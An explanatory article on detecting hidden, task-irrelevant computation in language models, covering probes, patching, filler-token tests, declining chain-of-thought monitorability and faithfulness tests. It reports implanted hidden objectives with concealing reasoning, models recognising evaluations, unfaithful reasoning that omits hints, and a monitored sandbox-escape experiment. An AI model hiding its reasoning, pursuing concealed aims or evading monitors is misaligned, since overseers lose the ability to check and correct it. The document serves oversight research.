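# Detecting task-irrelevant internal computation in language models

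## What counts as computation outside the assigned task

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next short piece. It does a great deal of arithmetic before producing each piece, and most of this does not appear in the text. Task-irrelevant computation is the part of this hidden arithmetic that the assigned task does not call for. It might be work on a second problem alongside the visible one, pursuit of an unstated aim, or a stray association that serves no purpose. To detect it, researchers use behavioural tests, which compare a model's inputs with its outputs, and interpretability, the study of the numbers inside the network.

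Interest in task-irrelevant computation comes mostly from people who have to oversee language models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which observers can tell what a system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives observers something to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended reading this reasoning but acknowledged that some misbehaviour would still go undetected. More may go undetected now. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Solving a problem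 this way is still work on the assigned task, and most published experiments address only this kind of computation, not whether a model also computes things that nobody asked for.

### The machinery

In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic study of its own Claude models, researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model continued with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it is hard to see how anyone would get from webs to eight without thinking of a spider.

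The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 splits "crookedly" into fragments that include "ook" and "edly".) At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each of the network's layers in turn reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Before the first layer, the vector holds little more than the identity of its own token. After the last layer, multiplying the vector by a fixed matrix gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and here "8" scores highest. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the model appends to the text before running again. The vector's value at a particular layer and position is called a hidden state or activation.

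Attention moves information between positions. At every position, an attention layer computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the residual stream. The last word of the prompt, "is", can therefore pick up what the lower layers computed at "webs". The software that runs the model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache keeps unwritten results from "webs" available to every later token, although someone reading the text can't see them.

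The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can compute without writing anything down. Attention at one layer can use only what the layer below produced at earlier positions, so results move up through the layers and never back down. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each step of a problem needs the result of the previous one, a fixed number of layers can complete only so many unwritten steps. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots before the answer, don't raise this limit because they add positions but no layers. A chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, does allow more steps. Once the model has written "spider" as a token, the word enters the next forward pass at the first layer, and every layer can work on it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought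 through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as the only path from late layers back to early ones in a transformer, the standard design for today's language models.

Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. For the example, they would collect hidden states *h* from many prompts that hint at spiders and many that hint at ants, then fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for spiders and negative for ants. They would fit the probe on one set of prompts and score it on another. *Conditional probing* (2021) formally describes this standard set-up. Probes can be very accurate. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment on a model of a board game in which probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. A lens, which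 turns a hidden state into a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, doesn't need labelled examples. Researchers used a lens to find "spider" in the middle layers of Claude.

Activation patching goes beyond reading hidden states by replacing those in one run with those from another and measuring how the output changes. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used this method on small models with a prompt that repeats a name. The researchers wrote a control prompt with a different name at the second mention. They ran the original prompt but, in layers from a quarter to half of the way up, replaced the hidden state at the second mention with the one from the control run, and measured how the scores of the candidate answers changed. Because the text stayed the same, any change in the scores had to come from the replaced state. The Claude researchers made a similar but narrower edit. They replaced only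 the "spider" component of the hidden states with an "ant" component, and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

### Four kinds of unwritten work

Identifying the spider is hidden computation, meaning processing that leaves no readable trace in the text. It still serves the assigned task, because a model can't work out the number of legs without identifying the animal. Much hidden computation is presumably like this, so a method that flags every instance would be useless.

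By-products are computation that serves no purpose. For example, when an unrelated sentence such as "Springs compress under load" comes before a factual question, the model processes that sentence too. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found that at the positions of irrelevant words, the model adds vectors to the residual stream that favour associated words. It also found that this material can still be present, alongside the information that supports the answer, when the model makes its prediction. The paper was written to explain why irrelevant context makes answers worse, so by-products are not always harmless.

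A side task is extra work that the prompt requests alongside the main task. The Claude researchers told the model to copy out "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 without writing it down. At the "ook" in "crookedly", the lens gave words like "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven", and in the last layers "edly", the next fragment to write. The copied sentence contained none of the arithmetic. Side tasks are a slightly artificial example of irrelevant computation, because the prompt asks for the sum and it is irrelevant only to the copying. They are convenient for testing because the experimenter knows exactly what a good method should find.

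A hidden objective is an aim that the model pursues without stating it. Researchers usually implant one to test detection methods, and the resulting model is called a model organism. A hidden objective can determine the very output that the user asked for. Ashuach and colleagues built a model whose verdicts on loan applications followed a concealed rule, while its written reasoning justified each verdict from the applicant's finances.

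A computation is therefore task-irrelevant if the assigned task does not call for it, whether or not it changes the answer. Defining irrelevance as having no effect on the answer would exclude the loan model, which is the case people worry about most. It would also include some computation that serves the task. Suppose a model reaches "8" by two routes at once, recalling what spiders look like and recalling a stock phrase about eight-legged creatures. Removing either route leaves the answer unchanged, yet both are ways of working out the answer.

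### An earlier term: hidden cognition

Much of the discussion uses the broader term "hidden cognition". In *Hidden Cognition Detection Methods and Benchmarks*, Colognese (2024) defines an AI as performing hidden cognition if it is solving a task to produce some output and "evidence of this cognition is undetectable to an overseer" who sees only its inputs and outputs. One example is an AI that runs a city's energy grid and quietly starts to prioritize its own operational efficiency over the city's needs.

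Colognese's definition is open to the objection that it covers every forward pass. It includes identifying "spider" on the way to the answer "8", and any attention layer that moves a vector from one position to another. Colognese calls the definition "quite broad" and also gives a "somewhat" more specific version, which requires that the AI produce an outcome resulting from earlier computation and that an overseer watching its external behaviour could not have predicted that outcome beforehand. This version may exclude the wrong cases. It excludes the spider example, which seems right, because an overseer who knows about spiders can predict "8". But it also excludes a sum the model computes silently during a copying task, if the sum never leads to any outcome, even though this is a very clear case of task-irrelevant computation.

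Neither version of the definition mentions the model's assigned task. In another of the post's examples, a chatbot is instructed to end each answer with a related animal fact, so it ends a reply about rainbows by saying that butterflies see ultraviolet light. The model may choose butterflies entirely within one forward pass, where the choice isn't visible. That would count as hidden cognition under the definition, even though the instructions asked for it. Such a broad definition does little harm in a proposal for benchmarks, where easy cases are a sensible place to start, but it becomes a problem when someone treats evidence of hidden cognition as evidence of a hidden aim.

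### What a detection result can claim

Someone who reports having detected task-irrelevant computation may be making any of four claims, and each is harder to establish than the one before:

1. Hidden computation took place.
2. It was about X.
3. Something depended on it.
4. The assignment did not call for it.

The network must have computed something before it wrote "8", but the interesting claim is that it took two steps, from webs to spider and from spider to legs. It may instead have completed a familiar pattern, since text that mentions webs, legs and the number eight together is common. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues raise the same doubt about correct answers to complex questions in general. Harder problems provide better evidence. A commenter under Colognese's post imagines giving a model the product of two large primes and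 finding that a linear probe on its hidden states recovers the remainder when the smaller prime is divided by three. A linear probe cannot factor large numbers, so the model must have done nearly all of the computation, though the probe might supply a last step.

The commenter grants that such a model need not be "thinking about" remainders at all, so evidence that computation took place does not establish what it was about. A probe detects whatever separates its training examples. One trained on prompts about spiders and prompts about ants may succeed by picking up the word "webs" in the prompt. *An experiment on hidden cognition* shows how much this can matter. It used a small decision tree to define a trigger condition over user profiles. An employed man with a doctorate met the condition, for example, and so did an unemployed man who was married. Before Llama-3-8B-Instruct had learned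 anything about the tree, a probe could tell from its hidden states whether a profile met the condition with 74% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Gender alone correlates with the condition, and the model encodes gender whether or not it has learned the tree.

The author then trained the model to include the word "surprise" in its answers whenever the condition held, and probe accuracy rose to 100%. About 200 further training examples were enough to remove this behaviour, but probe accuracy was still about 90%. After 10,000 examples it was about 85%, well above the original 74%. Some trace of the trigger therefore remained, but the author could not tell whether it was the whole rule or fragments of it, and the post calls the experiment "quite uninformative". That seems too harsh, because the experiment clearly shows that probes can still detect a property in a model after it has stopped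 affecting visible behaviour.

Showing that a result depended on a computation requires an intervention. When the vector for "ant" replaced the one for "spider" and the answer fell from 8 to 6, that was good evidence that the model used the animal to reach the answer. Swaps of the intermediate concept also took effect about 17% earlier in the network than direct swaps of the answer, which suggests that the spider swap didn't work merely by replacing some trace of "8" already in the vector. Across 50 similar two-step prompts, the swap made the matching new answer the top prediction in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. The failures are harder to interpret. In a related set of 192 swaps, they clustered where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly, so a swap with no effect may be a poor swap rather than proof that the model didn't use the concept.

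Sometimes, though, the concept does appear to be unused. In the same study, Claude was given a passage in Spanish, and the lens detected "Spanish" at similar rates whatever the question. When the model was asked for a famous author in the passage's language, replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the same replacement. It was plainly using the language in some form, but not through the representation that the lens could read. An observer with only the readouts could not have distinguished the two cases.

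Harding (2023) proposes a criterion on which a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses that information to perform the task at hand. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that building the task into the criterion makes it less general. For sorting relevant from irrelevant computation, though, the tie to a task looks more like an advantage, because a model can use information without using it for its assigned task.

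The hidden states alone cannot show that the assignment did not call for a computation. The spider vector meets every criterion so far, since it is readable, the answer depends on it, and there is nothing wrong with it. If the same vector had appeared while the model was copying the sentence about the painting, it would have been out of place, though the measurement would have been identical. For a task as narrow as copying or counting legs, one can more or less list what the work requires. This is much harder for broader assignments. In safety evaluations of Claude, the lens sometimes gave words like "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had recognised the scenario as a test, though nobody had asked it to consider that. But a careful human assistant reading an implausible email would probably notice the same thing, and might do the job better as a result.

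## Measuring how much a model can compute without writing it down

The most direct behavioural test is to ask a model hard questions without letting it reason in writing. If the model answers correctly, it either did the work internally or remembered the answer. Researchers call the score no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) accuracy. They often repeat the test with filler tokens between the question and the answer, and call any gain in accuracy the uplift. Uplift suggests that the model used the extra positions to compute something, although other explanations fit some of the results just as well.

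### Running the test

*Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes a clear version of the procedure. The prompt contains ten solved problems with answers but no working, then a new problem and an instruction to reply with only a number. Where the developer's software allows it, the researcher also starts the model's reply with "Answer:" (called prefilling), so that the next token has to be part of the answer. The researcher then runs the same problems again with filler after each one, typically the numbers from 1 to 100 or 1 to 300.

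The choice of problems matters because a model may already know the answers. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, gave immediate correct answers to 80–90% of the problems from several well-known contests, and its success rate was unrelated to their difficulty, which suggests it had memorized many of the answers. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 mostly easy competition problems from less well-known sources, and checked that the model did worse on the harder ones. For one of them, Opus 4.5 correctly answered, without writing anything down, that there are 105 ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs, but only after seeing the problem five times. Under the same conditions, it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

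On these 907 problems Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% with no filler and 51.0% when the filler counted to 300, which is about 410 correct answers against 463. Greenblatt's test of the difference gave a p-value of 4 × 10⁻⁷, the probability of so large a gap if filler made no difference. A p-value that small implies a breakdown close to this one:

| | Right with filler | Wrong with filler |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without filler** | 381 | 29 |
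| **Wrong without filler** | 82 | 415 |

The p-value comes from scoring each problem in the table +1 if it went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 if nothing changed. The average score is (82 − 29)/907, or 0.058, with a standard error of about 0.0115, so the gain is about five standard errors from zero. If the two runs had used different sets of 907 problems, the standard error would have been about 0.023 and the p-value would have risen to about 0.01. Pairing helps because 796 of the 907 problems had the same result in both runs and add almost no noise. Filler also seems to have turned some right answers wrong, though a few of the switches in each direction are presumably due to chance.

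### Dots in place of reasoning

Early results were negative. Tamera Lanham found no benefit from filler tokens in Claude, and Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, later found none in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, asked whether transformers are unable to use filler tokens in principle or whether these models had never learned to. They trained a small transformer, with four layers and 34 million parameters, from scratch on puzzles chosen to suit filler tokens.

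In the main puzzle, 3SUM, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, counting only the last digit of each sum. For example, 05, 75 and 30 qualify, because 0 + 7 + 3 and 5 + 5 + 0 both end in zero. A list of 12 strings contains 220 possible triples. Attention compares positions two at a time, so checking triples directly is awkward.

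Pfau and colleagues describe how dots could help. The model could add one pair of strings at each dot, so 66 dots would cover every pair in a list of 12. In the next layer, it could check at each dot whether a third string cancels that pair's sum. At the position where it writes the answer, it would then check whether any dot had a match. A few layers are enough because the computation at each dot doesn't depend on the result at any other dot.

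The trained model reached 100% accuracy with dots, but without them it fell further behind as the lists grew, even after five times as many training steps. In a second puzzle, the model had to count pairs that sum to zero. The key for decoding the list came only at the end, so the model could do little useful work while reading the list. Accuracy reached 94% with filler after the key.

The model had difficulty learning to use the dots. It succeeded when the training data also contained worked solutions that wrote out the pair sums one after another, but not when the worked solutions were of a more natural kind, in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, although the models' design did not rule it out.

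Dots still add no layers, which limits the problems they can help a model solve. In complexity theory, transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of simple threshold gates can solve when its depth is fixed and its size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. Adding a polynomial number of dots makes the circuit bigger, but its size stays polynomial and its depth doesn't change, so a model with dots is still limited to TC⁰. Working out the result of a long series of shuffles, each starting from the outcome of the last, is believed to lie outside TC⁰, but a transformer can do it with a long enough chain of thought.

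Later dots can build on earlier ones through the stored keys and values, but each such step uses at least one layer. A model with 94 layers can therefore chain at most 94 of these steps, however many dots it is given. Greenblatt later wrote about questions in which the model must find one fact in order to look up the next, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. In a comment on that post, a reader of Redwood Research's blog suggested that reusing stored values might allow "rudimentary serial thinking", but the number of layers would limit this too.

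### Uplift in models that nobody trained to use filler

The negative results were out of date by the time Greenblatt ran the test in 2025. The earliest model to gain measurably from filler or repeated problems was Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it. A null result on one generation of models is evidently a poor guide to the next.

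Greenblatt also generated arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations. Opus 4.5's accuracy on these rose from 46.8% to 58.7% with counting to 100 as filler, but was only 55.5% with counting to 1,000. On the competition problems, the content of the filler hardly mattered, and accuracy was 50–51% with counting, dots or lorem ipsum. Those problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt acknowledges that filler might help only with arithmetic.

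Other models responded very differently. Filler cut the arithmetic score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 53.2% to 31.8%, but repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. GPT-5.2 gained eight points from repeats and almost nothing from filler. So a model that doesn't benefit from one kind of extra text may still benefit from another. Repeats are harder to interpret, though, because attention covers only earlier text. The model first processes the start of a problem without access to the end, and a repeat lets it process the start again with the whole problem available.

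*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It covers 17 types of filler, including prime numbers, animal names, US states and random characters, and tests 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Every setting within a task used the same 1,000 problems. The table gives percentage accuracy on nested arithmetic and on multiplying two four-digit numbers. An asterisk marks models that do not allow prefilling.

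| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 | 12.6 | 31.5 | 35.8 |
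| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 | 16.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |

Most of these scores have a standard error of between one and two points, so the smallest changes could be due to chance. Opus 4.5 clearly gained on both tasks. DeepSeek, Llama, GLM-4.7 and Kimi gained only on multiplication, while GLM-5 and the two Qwen models gained on neither.

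Counting is a poor filler for Qwen3-235B, which did better with some other types. Which fillers worked best also depended on the rest of the prompt. On multiplication, the fillers that hurt the model most with no solved examples in the prompt tended to help most with ten. Baherwani and colleagues count this sensitivity to content, and the differences between models, as signs of invisible reasoning, but it seems at least as natural to read them as signs of ordinary sensitivity to wording. If filler helped only by providing room to compute, it should matter very little whether the filler consisted of fruits or prime numbers.

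Wording can matter a lot. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero with a list of animal names as filler, because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote at length. The simplest version of this worry does not apply to Opus 4.5, because nearly every type of filler helped it, and deleting the sentence that told it what the filler was for made no difference.

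Attempts to train models to benefit from filler have largely failed. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B on multiplication by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and letting it choose its own filler. Its accuracy with no examples and no filler rose from 42.0% to 66.5%. But on a test of 10,000 problems, filler raised the trained model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, which is within the noise. Training it to imitate filler sequences written by Opus 4.5 also produced no gain from filler. They note that this is to be expected, because whatever Opus 4.5 computes at those positions is not in the text for another model to copy.

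### When a model reasons anyway

The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is by far the largest in the table, but probably the least reliable. Without prefilling, a model can ignore the instruction to answer immediately and write out its reasoning instead, and the researchers discard those replies. Models write out their reasoning more often on hard problems, so the remaining replies are disproportionately answers to easy ones.

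Baherwani and colleagues could measure the distortion in Opus 4.5 because it allows prefilling. Without prefilling, the model wrote out its reasoning in 61% of its replies on the arithmetic problems, and 67.4% of the remaining replies were correct. With prefilling, the model almost never wrote out its reasoning, and its accuracy was 57.0%. Discarding the replies with written reasoning had therefore inflated accuracy by about ten points, nearly as much as the model's genuine uplift of 11.2 points.

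Opus 4.6 wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies, which leaves fewer than 100 of the 1,000 problems. In a set-up that reduced that share to 68%, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 80.8%. Some of the uplift may be real, but we can't tell how much from these figures. Reports of no-CoT accuracy should therefore always include the share of replies that the researchers discarded.

### What the filler positions contribute

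The weights of Qwen3-235B are public, so Baherwani and colleagues could also look inside it. They used a third task, counting the variables in a short piece of code, on which animal names helped a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little. They ran the model with Fibonacci filler, then replaced the hidden states at the filler positions with those from a run with animal names, one layer at a time. They measured recovery, the share of the accuracy gap between the two fillers that each replacement closed:

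recovery = (patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci)

Recovery was above 90% at every sampled layer from 0 to 30, dropped to 54% at layer 50, and was slightly negative from layer 70 upwards. Replacing the state at a single position did not help, so recovery depends on the filler as a whole.

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers. But high recovery in the earliest layers is almost guaranteed, because replacing hidden states that the network has barely processed is much the same as typing animal names into the prompt. The decline in higher layers is more informative. If a replacement at layer 70 has no benefit, the later positions have presumably already received anything useful from the filler, mostly between layers 30 and 70. So something useful does pass from the filler to the answer. It might be partial results, since probes could recover the answer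 better from the animal names than from the Fibonacci numbers, or it might only be a signal that puts the model in a better state to answer.

Attention masking, which stops chosen positions from attending to certain others, helps separate these possibilities. On multiplication with no solved examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% without filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. The researchers then stopped the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question. Those positions could no longer compute anything about the question, but accuracy was still 60.7%. In another run of the same comparison, the scores were 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with filler, and 48.8% with masked filler.

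In this setting, at least, the uplift cannot come from the model working on the problem at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that it may come from redistributed attention or changed positions, since extra tokens draw some attention away from everything else and put more distance between the question and the answer. Either change might happen to suit a particular model. The researchers found no single pathway that explained the benefit across different types of filler.

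Nobody outside Anthropic can run the masking experiment on Opus 4.5, but moving the filler in front of the question is a similar test, because filler there cannot attend to the question either. Repeating the word "pause" after the question raised Opus 4.5's multiplication score from 71.8% to 80.7%, while repeating it before the question raised the score only to 73.4%. On arithmetic, moving the filler from after the question to before it turned a gain of 6.7 points into a loss of 1.6. This is fairly good evidence that Opus 4.5 uses the extra positions to work on the problem, but it isn't conclusive, because moving the filler also puts the answer right next to the question.

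Uplift alone therefore shows only that the filler changed the model's computation. To conclude that the model was reasoning at the filler positions, we would want to see the gain disappear when those positions can't attend to the question. Opus 4.5 passes a rough version of this test, but Qwen3-235B fails it on multiplication without examples.

A small gain from filler doesn't show that a model does little hidden computation. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.1 points from filler on arithmetic because it already solved 99.8% of the problems, each with five to seven operations, without written working. Even if discarding replies inflated that score somewhat, its hidden computation is far more impressive than any gain filler gave the other models. Plain no-CoT accuracy on hard problems is therefore a better measure of how much a model can compute without writing it down.

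### The trend

Greenblatt converts no-CoT accuracy into a time horizon to compare models whose scores are far apart. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a student who had qualified for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a selective high-school contest. A curve fitted to the results gives each model's horizon, which rises as the model solves problems that take people longer. Repeating the problem multiplied the horizon by only about 1.3, and filler increased it by at most a similar factor.

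Differences between generations of models are now much larger than that. The UK AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model tested before it solved problems that would take about six minutes. Both times are estimates, and the two studies may not have used identical scales, but a difference in scales is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold increase.

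The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". In its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute bases this conclusion on tests it ran before the models' release. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI also reported a marked fall in how well observers can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors.

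Part of the cause may be better pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) found that no-CoT reasoning improves as a base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so developers routinely reduce it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that the two are strongly correlated. If the relationship holds, developers can get more unwritten reasoning without aiming for it.

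Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. draganover mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers more than once. Looping would add the serial depth that filler cannot provide, and might account for some of the jump from six minutes to forty.

Wang and colleagues use no-CoT ability as an imperfect proxy for monitorability, alongside a second proxy, controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase controllability. The UK institute also tested controllability by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this more successfully than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands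 of words. A model that can both solve a problem without writing out its reasoning and choose what to write has most of what it would need to hide a line of thought. The institute's result covers only models that were explicitly told to omit content, and it gives no figure for how often models do so in ordinary use.

Another of the institute's experiments measures how well a model can disguise its actions, but it provides little evidence of hidden purposes or of what a model can compute without writing. Researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. The monitor had no access to the models' written reasoning, which might have set out the whole plan. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the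 attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

No-CoT tests, with or without filler, cannot show whether a model uses its capacity for hidden computation on anything other than the assigned task. They count correct answers to a set problem, so the score reflects only hidden computation on that task. Baherwani and colleagues also gave models a concealed arithmetic rule to satisfy, but the rule was in the prompt and was therefore part of the task. A model that was also computing something irrelevant would get the same score, or a slightly lower one if the extra work interfered.

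The tests are still useful for judging how much a model could hide. If a harmful plan takes more reasoning than a model can do silently, the model has to write some of that reasoning down, where a monitor might catch it. Researchers have measured this limit mostly on mathematics, so it is only a rough guide to how much planning or deception a model could do silently.

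## Testing whether the written reasoning carries the computation

A model's written reasoning helps an overseer only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reaches its answer. Researchers can't compare the text with that process directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They introduce something that influences the answer and check whether the text mentions it, or damage the text and check whether the answer changes. They also look for the answer in the model's hidden states before the text states it.

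### Planting a hint

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) found that a biased prompt can change a model's answer while the written reasoning justifies the new answer without mentioning the bias. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) ran hint tests on newer models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026), those models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

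*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a procedure for measuring unfaithful reasoning. The researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The researcher then picks one of the other options at random, say C, adds "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C" to the start of the prompt, and asks again. If the model doesn't switch to C, the question is excluded. If it does, a second model judges whether the reasoning mentions the hint. The unfaithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint.

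Zaman and Srivastava tried this on three small models with three sets of questions and three kinds of hint, and the rate was at least 80% in every combination. The models almost never mentioned subtler hints, such as an answer placed in the prompt's metadata or black squares marking the suggested option. In larger models the rate fell to as low as 65% on one set of questions.

The judge flagged only 31% of the texts that mentioned the hint, and only 36% of the texts it flagged did mention it. Its verdict on any single text is therefore unreliable, but the two kinds of error nearly cancel in the total. If the judge flags 100 texts, 36 of them mention the hint, and those 36 are 31% of all the texts that mention it, so the true total is about 116. The overall rate is roughly right, provided the texts that the researchers checked by hand were typical.

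Zaman and Srivastava accept that models leave hints out of their written reasoning, but argue that this may make the reasoning incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a short text can't include everything that affected an answer. To test this, they sampled 128 replies per question. If *n* replies followed the hint and *c* of those mentioned it, the chance of at least one mention among *k* replies drawn from those *n* is 1 − C(*n*−*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. With the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% at *k* = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for the other two small models.

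This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its replies would mention it at least once in 16 replies about 89% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava treat the nearly flat curves for the metadata and black-square hints as evidence against random mentions, but a mention rate close to zero would also produce flat curves. In any case, an overseer usually has only one reply to read.

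Their other experiment is more convincing. They took reasoning that the model had written with the hint in the prompt, removed the hint, and measured how likely the model now was to choose the hinted answer. They also did the reverse, adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning. For a hint that favours C, this gives two effects:

indirect effect = p(C, no hint, hinted reasoning) − p(C, no hint, original reasoning)

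direct effect = p(C, hint, original reasoning) − p(C, no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose the model gives C a probability of 10% with neither change, 50% with the hinted reasoning alone and 25% with the hint alone. The indirect effect is then 40 points and the direct effect 15. With the professor hint, the measured indirect effects were clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. So the hint changed the reasoning, which then influenced the answer. A monitor reading the text would find the argument for C but no sign that the hint had prompted it. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer away more directly, most of the influence didn't pass through the written reasoning.

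### Damaging the text

A more direct way to test whether an answer depends on the reasoning is to interfere with the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence, asked for an answer immediately, and counted how often it matched the answer given after the full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

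The model could answer most of the easy questions without written reasoning. It scored 96% on the easiest set with or without it, while reasoning raised its accuracy on the algebra problems from 28% to 43%. Reasoning can also change answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil-service exam, the answers depended on the reasoning more than they did on any other set except algebra, but accuracy rose by only one percentage point.

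Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a fictional people own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. They changed the 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning and let the model continue. It worked out 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, although the correct answer was slightly closer to 6%. The model was plainly using the written reasoning here, even though the question still contained the right figure.

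Jia and Mu developed this test further. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three written steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. For example, they changed a number in a calculation or inserted a confident statement that a wrong option was right. The model then carried the error through to a wrong answer, corrected it, or reached the right answer without acknowledging it. The table gives the percentage of continuations that carried the error through, with the model's accuracy on the original questions in brackets.

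| Model | School maths problems | Exam questions | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

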